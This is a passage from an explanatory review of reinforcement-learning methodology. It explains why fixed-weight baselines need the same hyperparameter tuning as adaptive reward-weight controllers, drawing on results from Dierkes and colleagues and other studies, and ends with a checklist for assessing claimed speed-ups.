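Dierkes and colleagues also show why a controller's baseline needs as much tuning as the controller. They searched for reward weights, learning settings such as the learning rate and discount factor, or both together. A search with PPO took as much training as 133 full runs, and one with SAC took as much as 80. They scored policies on the task itself, using distance walked for Humanoid and Ant (two simulated walking robots) and dirt removed for Wipe (a robot arm cleaning a table).

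| Task and learner | Defaults | Reward weights tuned | Learning settings tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, PPO | 4196 | 4464 | 4826 | 5433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3273 | 5284 | 4881 | 6033 |
| Ant, PPO | 6785 | 6706 | 8111 | 8049 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

On Ant, tuning the learning settings raised PPO's score by 20%, while tuning the reward weights alone didn't help. A study that tuned the learning rate for the controller run but left the fixed-weight run at its defaults could report a gain of that size even if adapting the weights had no effect.

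The best reward weights also depend on the learning settings. Dierkes and colleagues trained PPO on LunarLander, a task in which a probe must land quickly. For each pairing of a reward weight with a learning setting, they tested every combination of 100 values of each, with ten seeds per combination. The best weight on distance to the landing pad changed greatly with the learning settings, while the best weight on tilting hardly changed. Fixed weights tuned at one learning rate may therefore do badly at the rate that suits the controller.

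Tuning the reward and the learning settings together takes little extra effort. In most of the SAC experiments, the joint search matched the better of the two separate searches after about a third of its budget. *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026) also tuned reward constants and learning settings together, for a value-based learner on a car-parking task. Joint tuning improved the average score. The paper calls it "mandatory" for stable learning in tightly constrained control, but a single task is too little evidence for that conclusion.

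The settings a study lists for its own method help show whether it tuned that method more than the baseline. Lu and colleagues list three learning rates, four types of learning-rate schedule (one with two versions) and two clipping ranges for their gradient-based controller. Trying every combination would take 30 runs. A fair comparison would give the fixed weights a search of the same size, including the same learning settings.

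*Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each weighting method and found that differences between methods shrank with larger networks. A gain on a small network may therefore not carry over to a larger one.

Tuning can also overfit a method to the benchmark tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gave all its methods the same training budget and tested 30 design choices, of which only four clearly helped. It then developed a combined method by trying 24 configurations on four tasks. The combined method kept its high ranking when those four tasks were excluded, so its success wasn't just a result of fitting them.

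### A checklist for a claimed speed-up

1. **Measure.** Find out what the learning curves plot. If they show the weighted reward, and the weights differ between runs, they are not evidence of faster learning.
2. **Threshold.** Check whether the result holds at a higher threshold and at the end of training, and how the study treated runs that never got there.
3. **Fixed weights.** Look for a sweep. If there are only default or equal weights, the controller may just have found better fixed ones.
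4. **Need for change.** Look for a new run on the final weights and a replay on new seeds. Without a replay, credit for the speed-up may belong to a schedule.
5. **Other changes.** Make sure the fixed-weight runs used the same normalisation, resets and learning-rate schedule as the controller.
6. **Cost.** Add evaluation, failed settings and any outer-loop training to the controller's total, and add the search for weights to the baseline's.
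7. **Tuning.** Compare the number of settings tried for each method, including learning settings.
8. **Seeds.** Count training runs, not test episodes, and look for a confidence interval on the difference that comes from seeds not used for tuning.
9. **Task.** Check whether the researchers made rewards rare by removing them from an easier benchmark. Bahrpeyma warns that such tasks can keep a smooth structure that naturally sparse tasks lack, so the speed-up may not transfer.
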